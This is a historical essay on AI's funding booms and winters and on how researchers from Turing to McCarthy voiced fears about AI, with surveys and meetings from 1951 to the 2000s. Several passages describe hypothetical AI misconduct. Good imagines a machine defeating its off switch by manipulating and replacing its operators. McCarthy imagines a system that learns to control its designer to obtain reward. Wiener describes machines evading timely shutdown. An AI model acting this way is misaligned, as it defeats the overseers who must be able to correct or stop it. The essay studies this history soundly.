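# Concern about AI's risks, from the AI winters to the generative AI boom

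## What were the AI booms and winters?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people, such as translating a text or planning a route. Since the field got its name in the mid-1950s, it has attracted surges of money and publicity several times. Twice, by the usual count, both then fell sharply because results had not matched promises. Researchers call these falls AI winters, and they began in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. The present boom followed the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It is far larger than earlier booms and was still running in December 2026. The winters matter to the history of fears about AI because they changed what researchers could credibly promise, and perhaps what they were willing to warn about.

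### The first boom

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which about ten researchers attended. Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell founded the laboratories that came to dominate the field, at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. They favoured symbolic AI, in which a computer manipulates symbols according to rules of logic that programmers wrote.

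Most of the money came from the American military. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh describes how the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded well-connected groups in the 1960s without formal competitive review or asking for specific products. Expectations were high, and in 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations in much less than 25 years. The field had almost nothing to sell to businesses, so it depended on persuading a handful of sponsors that spectacular success was close.

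### ALPAC and Lighthill

Machine translation was the first field to lose its sponsors. American agencies wanted to read Soviet science quickly, and over ten years they spent some $20 million on translation by computer and related subjects. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise on whether to continue. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) described a test in which people who read Russian physics papers in raw machine translation were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Human editors could correct the output, but editing removed the saving. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, against $33 from outside contractors. There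 was also no shortage of translators, since about 500 were registered with the US Employment Service in Washington as looking for work. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and recommended that the government support the study of language by computer as a science, whatever its practical use.

That recommendation received less attention than the criticism. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, presented the findings as a victory of man over the computer. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, wrote that the committee had ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and had made an interest in the subject "almost shameful". He also thought the damage was easy to exaggerate. The Georgetown University project, which the committee had singled out, had received no funding since 1963, and another at the University of Texas continued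 until 1975. Much of the often-cited $20 million had probably been spent on computer equipment, leaving $12–13 million for research.

A few years later, Britain reassessed its own AI research. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, was receiving more and more applications for work on AI, and its chairman asked an outsider, the Cambridge applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill, for an opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and corresponding, and submitted his survey in 1972. The Council published it with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

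Lighthill divided AI into three categories, A, B and C. A was advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people at specific tasks, such as reading printed characters. C was computer-based study of the central nervous system, in which scientists use programs to test theories about the brain and the mind. He found respectable progress in both, though less than people had hoped. He also thought that A had more in common with control engineering, and C with psychology and neurobiology, than they had with each other. The claim that AI was a single field therefore rested on B, the "bridge" between them, which consisted mainly of building robots that imitate human abilities in a toy setting, such as a table of coloured blocks. He found the results in B so discouraging that he doubted whether AI was a valid field.

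Lighthill's main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine a set of facts or moves grows far faster than the set itself. A program that weighs 30 options at each of ten steps faces about 590 trillion sequences, and a faster computer can handle only another step or two. Lighthill observed that programs got round the problem only when programmers had supplied a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. He took this as a serious setback for anyone who hoped for general machine intelligence. He was also unimpressed by forecasts that respected scientists had sent him in 1972, which said machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

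The Council had asked Lighthill for help with grants, not for a view on AI's dangers. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, worked through Lighthill's papers and found that the Council had given him a preliminary steer. Haigh goes further and holds that the Council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. According to Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, the laboratory's senior scientists had quarrelled over administration and access to computers, and when the Council invited replies to Lighthill, Michie defended the work while his colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill. Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly afterwards.

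In the United States, the cause was mostly different. After Vietnam, Congress was uneasy about the military's hold on universities, and in 1973 it barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. The agency became DARPA, with the added D standing for "Defense". Haigh considers it unclear whether Lighthill's attack on one British laboratory also frightened funders abroad.

Haigh doubts that this period was a winter. The main American society for AI specialists grew from 1,241 members in 1973, when Lighthill's survey appeared, to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, though these should have been the worst years of the winter. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in print during the decade. But a field can gain members while its best-known laboratories lose money, and that is probably what happened. The cuts fell hardest on a few elite sites, and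 the people who worked there later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs.

### Expert systems and the second winter

One of the few programs Lighthill had praised was Dendral, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. Lighthill had been disappointed to find that programs worked only when they held a lot of knowledge about one subject. Dendral's co-creator, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, was more hopeful and concluded that researchers should collect such knowledge and sell it.

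The result was the expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions in a narrow domain. It combines a list of rules in the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this" with an inference engine, general-purpose software that applies the rules to a case. To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, turned their answers into rules and tested them on cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and went back to the specialist. Feigenbaum's group built one such system, Mycin, to diagnose blood infections. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

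This offer attracted companies because human experts are scarce and expensive. One success was XCON, a system that the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders into manufacturing specifications. Its first version had 480 rules, and DEC put the savings from XCON and a related system at more than $40 million a year. Governments also started AI programmes. Japan had announced a "Fifth Generation" computing project, and Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States for a national response. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress military applications, with a self-driving vehicle as a test case. Britain, where official interest had been low since Lighthill, started its Alvey programme. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites typical estimates of about $1 billion for investment in 1985.

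Expert systems were expensive to maintain. In Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Haigh notes that companies that had bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC kept 59 technical staff on the rules and infrastructure of its expert systems, which few other firms could afford. The programs were also brittle. A case slightly outside the rules could produce nonsense, and the system could not learn from the mistake. Even a system that worked might save little; Senator's example is medical diagnosis, which takes up only a small part of a doctor's job. The makers of specialised AI computers had a separate problem, as ordinary workstations overtook their machines at a much lower price.

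DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned towards conventional high-performance computing. Start-ups failed or were sold, and the collapse closely resembled the "AI winter" that speakers at a 1984 conference had warned of. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and bottomed out around 1999.

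Historians disagree about when the winters began and ended, and even how many there were. Senator places one from the mid-1970s to 1980 and another from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Online summaries quoted by Haigh give 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, but Haigh recognises only one winter, which started in the late 1980s and lasted about two decades. The dates differ partly because money, membership, conference attendance and public interest fell at different times. The decline was not worldwide, and in South Korea AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Much of the work continued under other names. Companies kept automating decisions with rules but called the product "business logic", and researchers who did not want to be associated with AI described their subject as machine learning or pattern recognition.

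### The return

Neural networks were among the approaches that survived. They had been part of AI in the 1950s before the symbolic approach displaced them. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns from examples instead of following rules written by people, adjusting the strength of its connections to reduce the difference between its answers and the right ones. Researchers showed in 1986 how to train networks with several layers this way, but the method needed far more data and computing power than most of them had.

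By 2012 both were available. That year Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network named AlexNet in a contest for recognising objects in photographs, and it won by a wide margin. Technology companies began to spend billions of dollars on the approach. In 2017 researchers at Google proposed the transformer, a network design that could be trained efficiently on many processors at once. It made possible the large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word and can then write, answer questions or produce computer code. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let people use such a model through a simple chat window. The label "artificial intelligence" came back into use as well. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Haigh attributes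 its revival to decades of films and novels, which had made it familiar in a way that "machine learning" never was.

Corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024, according to Stanford University figures that Senator cites. After adjusting for the rough tripling of American consumer prices since 1985, this was more than eighty times the estimate for the height of the expert-systems boom, although the two totals may not count the same things. Senator also searched the proceedings of a leading AI conference for titles that mention large language models and found one in 2022, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

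### Attention, concern and the risks people have in mind

These figures don't show whether anyone was afraid of AI. Researchers can measure attention, or how much people discuss a subject, by counting news articles or words in books. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked, and it can change independently of attention. Haigh's counts show that discussion of AI and expert systems surged together in the 1980s, but word counts don't distinguish sales brochures from warnings.

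People who are equally worried may also fear different things. Some worry about present harms, meaning damage that AI already does or plainly threatens, such as job loss, misinformation, fraud, bias and surveillance. Others fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems (older writers spoke of a "takeover" by machines). The gravest version is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently strips humanity of control over its future. A poll that finds half the public worried about AI doesn't show which of these respondents meant unless it includes further questions.

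No single measure tracks AI's booms and winters from the 1970s to today. Counts of the term "artificial intelligence" cover the whole period, but researchers dropped the term and later took it up again. By 2010, books mentioned it less than a third as often as at its 1980s peak, even though the work behind the present boom was well under way. Membership and conference attendance figures have a similar problem, because specialists moved to new societies and spread across about a dozen conferences, where two had once dominated. They also cover only specialists, not the general public.

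Surveys come closer to measuring concern. The earliest survey of researchers on the subject dates from 1972, but later surveyors chose their experts differently and asked different questions. Even identical wording would not make the results comparable, because the technology it refers to has changed. A respondent in 1985 who heard "artificial intelligence" might have thought of an expert system or a film robot. Today, as Haigh remarks of his own university, people who use the phrase almost certainly mean generative AI, which produces text and images.

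The evidence for a shift in concern consists of archives and published arguments for the 1970s, newspaper collections for the decades since, and repeated polls mainly for recent years. Comparisons are most reliable where one organisation has asked the same kind of sample the same question more than once. A newspaper count from 1985 and an opinion poll from 2025 can at most suggest whether concern rose or fell, not by how much, because they don't share a unit of measurement.

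## What dangers did researchers see before and during the first winter?

Before artificial intelligence had a name, scientists were warning that machines might take control. In 1972 a group of AI researchers listed dangers including political manipulation and systems nobody could understand. Most of these warnings came before the funding cuts of the mid-1970s. The main dispute of the winter years began in 1976, when an MIT professor published a book attacking much of his colleagues' work.

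### Early warnings

Alan Turing, the mathematician whose theory underlies the modern computer, gave two talks on the subject in 1951. In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, Turing (1951) asked an audience in Manchester to assume that intelligent machines were possible and consider what would follow. He expected that once machines began to think, they would soon surpass people, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He therefore thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as Samuel Butler had imagined in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

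In the other talk, which the BBC broadcast that May, Turing compared machines with pigs and rats. He said that either species might in theory overtake humans, but that nobody worried about it because it would take millions of years. If machines overtook humans at all, they would almost certainly do so within a thousand years. Even if people kept them subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, he thought humanity should feel greatly humbled. He didn't explain how machines would take control or why they would want to. His tone was ironic, and scholars disagree about whether he meant to warn the public or to tease intellectuals, who he expected would oppose the research for fear of losing their jobs.

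Norbert Wiener of MIT had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he began by rejecting the comforting belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. Draughts programs already adjusted their strategy by studying records of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of this they could beat their programmers.

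A programmer could in principle work out what such a machine was doing, but more slowly than the machine acts. Wiener compared this to a driver whose brakes work but who sees the wall too late to avoid hitting it. People who cannot keep up with a machine may not find out in time that they should turn it off.

Wiener also warned that machines might pursue goals too literally, a problem their speed made worse. He compared this to stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In one, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A bottle factory set to maximise production might likewise bankrupt its owner, who would not realise that he should have stopped it six months earlier until the unsaleable bottles had piled up. Wiener thought it quite likely that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine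 would have to learn from war games, since nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

Wiener also saw a contradiction in what people wanted from machines, which he illustrated with slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible. He asked scientists to keep examining where their work might lead, rather than to stop it, and he denied that faster was always better.

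The statistician I. J. Good had worked closely with Donald Michie at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. He started from a different idea, that machines might one day design machines. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

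The argument holds only if no ceiling stops the improvement early. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, reaching the level of a baby would mostly take money, and a little more would produce a baby Newton, which researchers could educate and then ask to design its successor. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. An editor of the volume was less sure and added a note that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time.

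Good was far keener on building the machine than Wiener would have been. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opened with the claim that human survival depended on building it early. Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* points out that later writers often leave out both this claim and his condition that the machine be docile. Good sounds like a pure enthusiast if the condition is missing, and readers who don't see the opening claim can easily mistake him for someone who wanted to slow the work down.

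Good took the danger seriously, and his ideas about it changed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) collects his writings on the subject. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to make machines aim to serve people. In 1962 he expected unemployment and overpopulation, and he wanted the United Nations to control a single machine to prevent conflict between rival ones. By 1970 he doubted that an off switch would help, because a clever machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed. He proposed an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

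Muehlhauser also quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that a superintelligent machine would be most useful to a government that gave it all available information and followed its advice. Cade thought any major nation that did so might dominate the others, which would then have to hand over control to machines of their own or submit to the nations that had.

### A poll on takeover

These texts don't show how many researchers were worried, though Good thought it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. The earliest known count is a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Michie published the results at the end of *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article mostly about technical progress that appeared in *Nature* in February 1973.

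Most of the 67 respondents thought that achieving their field's long-term goal would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. When asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, roughly half of those who answered called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

Most of them thought human-level machines were decades away. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes their forecasts as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives a median of 50 years and notes that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong in 2015. The forecasts were more cautious than those in most later surveys, where the median was usually 30 to 40 years, and much more cautious than Good's guess of 1978. A researcher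 in 1972 could therefore regard takeover as a substantial risk and still see no reason to act soon.

The poll has several weaknesses. Michie did not report the response rate or how many people skipped the takeover question. The question had no time limit, so "ultimate" could mean a century or a millennium. He mentioned no answer between "negligible" and "substantial", so it is unclear what someone who saw a small but real risk would have chosen. Grace believes that respondents had only about five dates to choose from, so some who meant 35 years may have ticked 50. She also counts 63 respondents rather than 67. A 1973 table by two other researchers, Firschein and Coles, appears to contain the same data, so it is not an independent check.

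Researchers answered the poll in 1972, just before the funding cuts. Nobody is known to have repeated it during the winter, and Grace knew of no other survey on human-level AI for the next three decades. The poll therefore cannot show whether the cuts made researchers more or less worried.

### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

AI Impacts was unsure whether Michie had run the poll himself, but the archives suggest that he did. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found the same questionnaire among the papers of a meeting Michie organised in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy. Michie gave each participant two copies, one for the first day and one for the last.

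Michie had spent almost two years arranging the meeting with its funder, the Rockefeller Foundation. Ten men took part. Michie came from Edinburgh, McCarthy and Cordell Green from Stanford, Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London and John Alan Robinson from Syracuse University. Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow worked for Xerox, Peter Will for IBM and Takayasu Ito for Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, was a director of the Bank of Scotland, and Michie wanted him there as a "lay assessor".

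The group's expertise was narrow for its subject. William Olson, who ran the villa, thought it badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a genuine member of the conference. But Olson counted her among the wives, and Green left her out of his written outline, so nobody can now tell what she contributed.

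The papers Michie circulated included Good's on the ultraintelligent machine and one by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had helped found the Edinburgh department and had since left for Bristol. Gregory argued that serious social effects often have causes that nobody notices at the time. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had encouraged builders to put up poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and people there fell ill. He also discussed a machine that would replace a judge, and argued that measuring outcomes could not settle whether to use it, because the question was a moral one. Michie had used this paper to win over the Rockefeller Foundation, but Gregory did not attend the meeting, which relied more on forecasts than on moral argument.

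Green's unpublished outline lists the dangers the group discussed:

- People might lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they could no longer understand complex systems.
- Autonomous networks that ran cities might disregard human values.
- Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs", or allow a democratic majority to tyrannise others through better methods of detection, persuasion and coercion.
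- Countries might enter cut-throat competition over the technology.

Three of these dangers depend on people misusing machines or competing over them, and don't require machines to have goals of their own. Even the loss of control the group had in mind was gradual. Michie warned in Nature that city dwellers could come to depend on linked systems for electricity, traffic, police, banking and hospitals that nobody fully understood or controlled as a whole. This is closer to Wiener's worry about machines too fast for people to follow than to Turing's picture of machines taking over.

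Most of the remedies were technical. The group suggested auditing computer programs, building programs that could explain other programs, and writing software to teach people how to use intelligent systems. It also considered having the state monitor and control access to large databases as a defense against megalomaniacs. That may have created a new problem, since the group also feared governments with better means of detection and coercion. Green also recorded the prospect of people "merging" with intelligent systems to form mixed societies, but the group could not agree whether this was good or bad.

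The participants signed a cautious joint conclusion, acknowledging that computing was already having increasingly important social consequences but stating that machine intelligence needed more time to develop to any significant degree. They did not commit to any further work.

### Was it too early to act?

Powell calls the claim that 1972 was too early "disingenuous". She argues that researchers made it because their funding was under threat and because they were confident that AI would help solve the problems it caused. Her evidence for the funding motive rests mainly on timing and is strongest in Michie's case.

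In April 1971 Michie was planning a meeting on "some very startling social repercussions". He listed unemployment, damage to people's view of their own intellect, and military dangers, but no benefits. Lighthill's inquiry then put the funding of Michie's laboratory in doubt. In February 1972 Michie wrote defiantly that Lighthill should either be for his side or "get with it", and tried to put Lighthill in touch with American researchers. By June the meeting was to cover both good and bad applications. Green's outline gives the two roughly equal space, and its good applications include tools for artists, computer-based education and an "overwhelming" contribution to science. The meeting also had a new title, which referred to the "social implications" of the research, whereas the old one had mentioned researchers' "social responsibility".

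The shift is even clearer in the account of the meeting that Michie published in Nature. He described a single danger, people's dependence on systems they could not understand, and left out the megalomaniacs, the tyranny and the international competition. He wrote more about the benefits, such as factories that could once again make one-off goods and amateurs who could build their own houses. Michie knew about Lighthill's attack when he wrote the article, because its first reference is Lighthill's survey, then still unpublished. But he probably wasn't trying to hide the field's dangers from its sponsors, since just above this account he printed the answers showing that many researchers saw a substantial risk of machines taking over.

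Powell writes only that Lighthill's report "might have influenced" Michie's priorities, and she quotes no letter in which he connects the agenda with Lighthill. The change could also have come from the Rockefeller Foundation, the other participants or two years of planning. Funding pressure plausibly explains why benefits were added to the programme. It explains the decision to put off action less well, because two participants who also had doubts about the timing were in a different position from Michie.

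One was Balfour, a banker with no research grant to protect, who was also unsure whether the time was right for such an exercise. The other was McCarthy. Powell quotes him as saying it was "too early to speculate", but she takes the phrase from a 2016 book by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who also wrote, wrongly, that he had refused to attend. McCarthy gave his own view in a letter to Michie that April, setting out what he planned to say. Powell places him at MIT, but he wrote on Stanford letterhead, and a British funding review was little threat to him there.

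McCarthy (1972) speculated that machines more intelligent than people in every way were probably possible. He thought they might be five years away or five hundred, because the fundamental discoveries were still to come. He also thought people and robots would not live as equals for long, since a machine as clever as a person would become much cleverer with the next generation of computer. He did not expect machines to want freedom or power, because somebody would have to program those motives into them.

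The one serious danger McCarthy saw was that researchers might build a system that improved itself in ways they did not understand. If they trained it to make its designer press a reward button, it might learn to control the designer because that was easier than pleasing him. McCarthy considered existing attempts "too primitive to be dangerous", and he preferred that people first understand intelligence and then write programs based on that understanding.

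McCarthy wrote in the letter that policy on human-level AI could wait until scientists knew more, because anyone who understood AI well enough to build it would also know more about its consequences. He added that one of the first things to ask an intelligent machine would be what the various policies for using it would lead to. He doubted the meeting would be useful and feared the participants might waste one another's time.

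This reasoning holds only if people understand the machine they consult. A system that had learned to control its designer could not be trusted to advise him on policy. Today's neural networks are more like the kind McCarthy considered risky than the kind he hoped for, since they learn from examples and their makers only partly understand how they work. But if McCarthy was mistaken, it was about how AI would be built, and he had argued for his view openly. The letter fits Powell's second motive, faith in the technology, much better than her first.

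Michie kept pursuing the subject when his funding came under attack. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour told him there was little support for it among the others. He then tried to reconvene the group on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each attempt failed for lack of money and participants. His letters to Balfour show his frustration with the other participants' lack of interest. He turned instead to people outside the field, inviting an Oxford historian and Shirley Williams, a minister in the Labour government. In 1977 he raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad, and at some point before 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course on it at Edinburgh.

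These attempts are the best evidence of how a leading researcher behaved during the British winter. They show that he could not interest his colleagues, and they don't suggest that he had become afraid to talk about danger. Money for almost any AI meeting was probably hard to find in those years, so it is difficult to separate indifference from a shortage of money. But Balfour had reported the lack of interest soon after the first meeting, before the deepest cuts.

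Few other warnings are known from the mid-1970s. Muehlhauser's timeline includes a 1974 article by Julius Lukasiewicz, who repeated Good's idea that human survival might depend on an ultraintelligent machine and added that the machine might also make humanity redundant. The next entry is a 1977 novel, and there is nothing more until 1982. Muehlhauser listed only arguments he considered new and called the list incomplete, so the gap is only weak evidence that researchers had stopped discussing the dangers.

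### Weizenbaum and his critics

Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor of computing at MIT, wrote the most prominent criticism of AI from inside the field. In an article that Michie had chosen as background for the Serbelloni project, Weizenbaum complained that the typical essay on computers and society trusted computer scientists to protect the public. He wanted readers to consider the side effects of computing, including changes in how people see themselves, and to look for human answers to human problems.

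Weizenbaum went further in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). According to *A Computer and Its Man*, RAND's review of the book, he set out to show that computers ought not to do certain things and that scientists ought not to do certain kinds of research. Turing, Wiener and Good had worried about what would happen if machines became too clever or too fast for people to control. Weizenbaum objected to handing over some human tasks even to a machine that performed them well, so building a safer or more capable program would not answer his objection.

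He objected more broadly to treating every question as a technical one. Teaching notes from the University of St Andrews, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describe one of his examples. During the Vietnam War, some scientists wanted to stop carpet bombing but did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they suggested that the military make widespread use of landmines instead.

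Weizenbaum called the leading AI researchers the "artificial intelligentsia", and several of them criticized him in return. Michie believed that reason and technology were on balance forces for good, and he wrote in a review that a committed scientist who shared this belief would react against Weizenbaum's "demagogy". McCarthy wrote a long review and warned outsiders that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind the book. Weizenbaum (1976) called that suggestion "bizarre and absurd" and McCarthy's tactics indecent.

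Weizenbaum also accused McCarthy of misreading him by taking one of the book's main points to be that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. He replied that the book's main point, if it had a single one, was that no one way of seeing the world is enough, whether it comes from computing, science, religion or politics. The misunderstanding mattered because a researcher can refute a claim about what computers cannot do by building one that does it, but no experiment can settle whether a computer ought to act as a judge, as Gregory had said in 1971.

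Other colleagues were less hostile. Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"*, praised McCarthy's review but thought harsh and sometimes shrill accusations had obscured the book's important concerns. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought even readers who were not alarmed could benefit from the challenge to sharpen their moral criteria. Bruce Buchanan had worked on Dendral, the chemistry program that Lighthill admired. Dendral's co-creator, Joshua Lederberg, also reviewed the book. When Lederberg (1976) sent his review to McCarthy, McCarthy asked to add it to the comments he was collecting on the book.

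Powell argues that Weizenbaum and the Serbelloni group agreed on more than their quarrel suggests. Both worried about programs that nobody could understand, expected much of the harm to come from side effects, and thought AI might damage people's view of themselves. But the group had proposed audits, education and more research, with no limits on its own work. Weizenbaum wanted researchers to leave some of that work undone, which was much less welcome in a field already losing its sponsors.

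The reviewers gave reasons other than the winter for their angry replies. Michie defended science in general, and McCarthy had opposed early restrictions in 1972, four years before the book appeared. The argument also continued after the winter. In 1986, at the height of the boom in expert systems, McCarthy (1986) wrote *Reply to Weizenbaum*, in which he remarked that he had already dealt with Weizenbaum's views "at more than sufficient length".

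## Did the second winter make researchers reluctant to discuss long-term danger?

By the mid-1980s, the danger AI researchers discussed most was that their field would disappoint its funders. When it did, many of them dropped the name "artificial intelligence" and made smaller claims. For about twenty years, few of them spoke in public about what might happen if machines became as intelligent as people. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has argued that researchers denied the danger partly to defend their field. A simpler explanation is that AI worked too poorly to worry the people building it. This explanation fits the years before 2012 better, but Russell's is more plausible for the dispute that followed.

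### The panel of 1984

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held its 1984 conference in Austin, Texas, while the market for expert systems was growing fast. *Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson, 1984) describes an exhibition hall full of companies showing AI products. One panel discussed whether the boom would end badly, and *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript.

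Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing deep unease among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. He sketched a worst case for 1989. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its autonomous vehicles failed to roll, Japan would get out of computing, every start-up would fail, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", but he did not think even a milder version was very likely.

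Marvin Minsky was not on the panel, although popular histories tend to credit the warning either to him and Roger Schank or to Schank and John McDermott. McDermott, who had built the first version of XCON at Carnegie Mellon, argued the opposite, that customers who found AI did less than they had hoped would become better informed and keep paying. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would hold and probably grow. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting.

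Schank, also of Yale, was the gloomiest. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had barely studied the subject. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, the companies' presidents to complain to top Defense Department officials, and research to lose its funding. He considered the press and public opinion irrelevant.

The only speaker to dwell on harm to people outside the field was a journalist, Mitchell Waldrop of *Science*. That week he had attended a seminar run by the novelist Isaac Asimov, where members of the public seemed to him both fearful and hopeful. Some feared that computers would be used to watch and manipulate them, and others feared becoming cogs in a vast machine. Waldrop also described a "Frankenstein" anxiety, the fear of being replaced and losing one's job. He urged researchers to take a position on these fears, as physicists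 did on arms control and chemists on toxic waste. Nobody took up the suggestion in the discussion that followed, which was mostly about training, conferences and whether expert systems worked. Superintelligent programs came up only when John McDermott said that, in his experience, customers did not seriously expect them.

An audience member told Schank that his group at a very large company was trying to drop the term "AI" to keep expectations down. So researchers and their customers were learning to promise less before the winter began. That lesson also discourages warnings about superintelligence, because anyone who gives one must first claim that such machines are possible.

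### Fears about military software

Some computer scientists did warn the public in the 1980s, but their concern was that armed forces would rely on software that did not work. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of discussions at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, criticised the Strategic Computing Initiative soon after it began. Its members argued that AI would be least reliable in the confused and unforeseen situations typical of war, and that relying on it could make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

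The best-known critic was David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for the US Navy for years and did not object to military research in general. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, and explained why in a series of short essays. The shield's software would have to tell warheads from decoys and aim weapons at the warheads within minutes. Its programmers could not predict what an attack would look like, could not test the system under realistic conditions, and would have no time to correct errors once a battle began. Parnas did not expect AI to help. Programmers built expert systems by trial and error, which he thought made the systems even less trustworthy than ordinary software.

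AI researchers joined the protest. The journalist John Markoff, who was covering Silicon Valley at the time, told Robohub that many opposed the missile shield. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that Geoffrey Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in the shield.

These protests are evidence against the idea that researchers habitually kept quiet about danger to protect their income. The critics attacked programmes run by the Pentagon, which paid for much of the field, and at least two of them gave up positions. But they were warning that machines were too unreliable to be trusted with weapons, which fitted the low opinion of AI that soon became widespread.

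### Smaller claims and other names

After the boom collapsed, AI grants became harder to get, and there were fewer openings for graduate students and young researchers. Most established professors stayed in their posts but described their work differently. Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained that nobody talked any more about reproducing the whole range of human intelligence and that the field had retreated into "specialized subproblems". Some of the most successful work had never been called AI. According to Communications of the ACM, IBM's speech recognition group did not regard its work as AI, although DARPA had funded speech recognition under that name.

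In October 2005 five robot vehicles completed a 132-mile course through the Nevada desert. In the New York Times article *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (2005), Markoff described this as the return of a field that had "overpromised and underdelivered" for decades. He added that at the low point some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of being taken for wild-eyed dreamers.

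The effect on discussion of danger is harder to document. Russell ran a workshop in the late 1990s called "The Big Picture". *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), notes by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, records his recollection that he left with the impression that most people in the field did not want to think about the long-term effects of major advances. Other workshops on human-level AI had considered whether it was feasible, but not how good or bad the results might be. If that is right, modesty cannot be the whole explanation, since some researchers discussed very capable machines but left out the consequences. However, this evidence is Russell's memory, about fifteen years later, of meetings he found frustrating.

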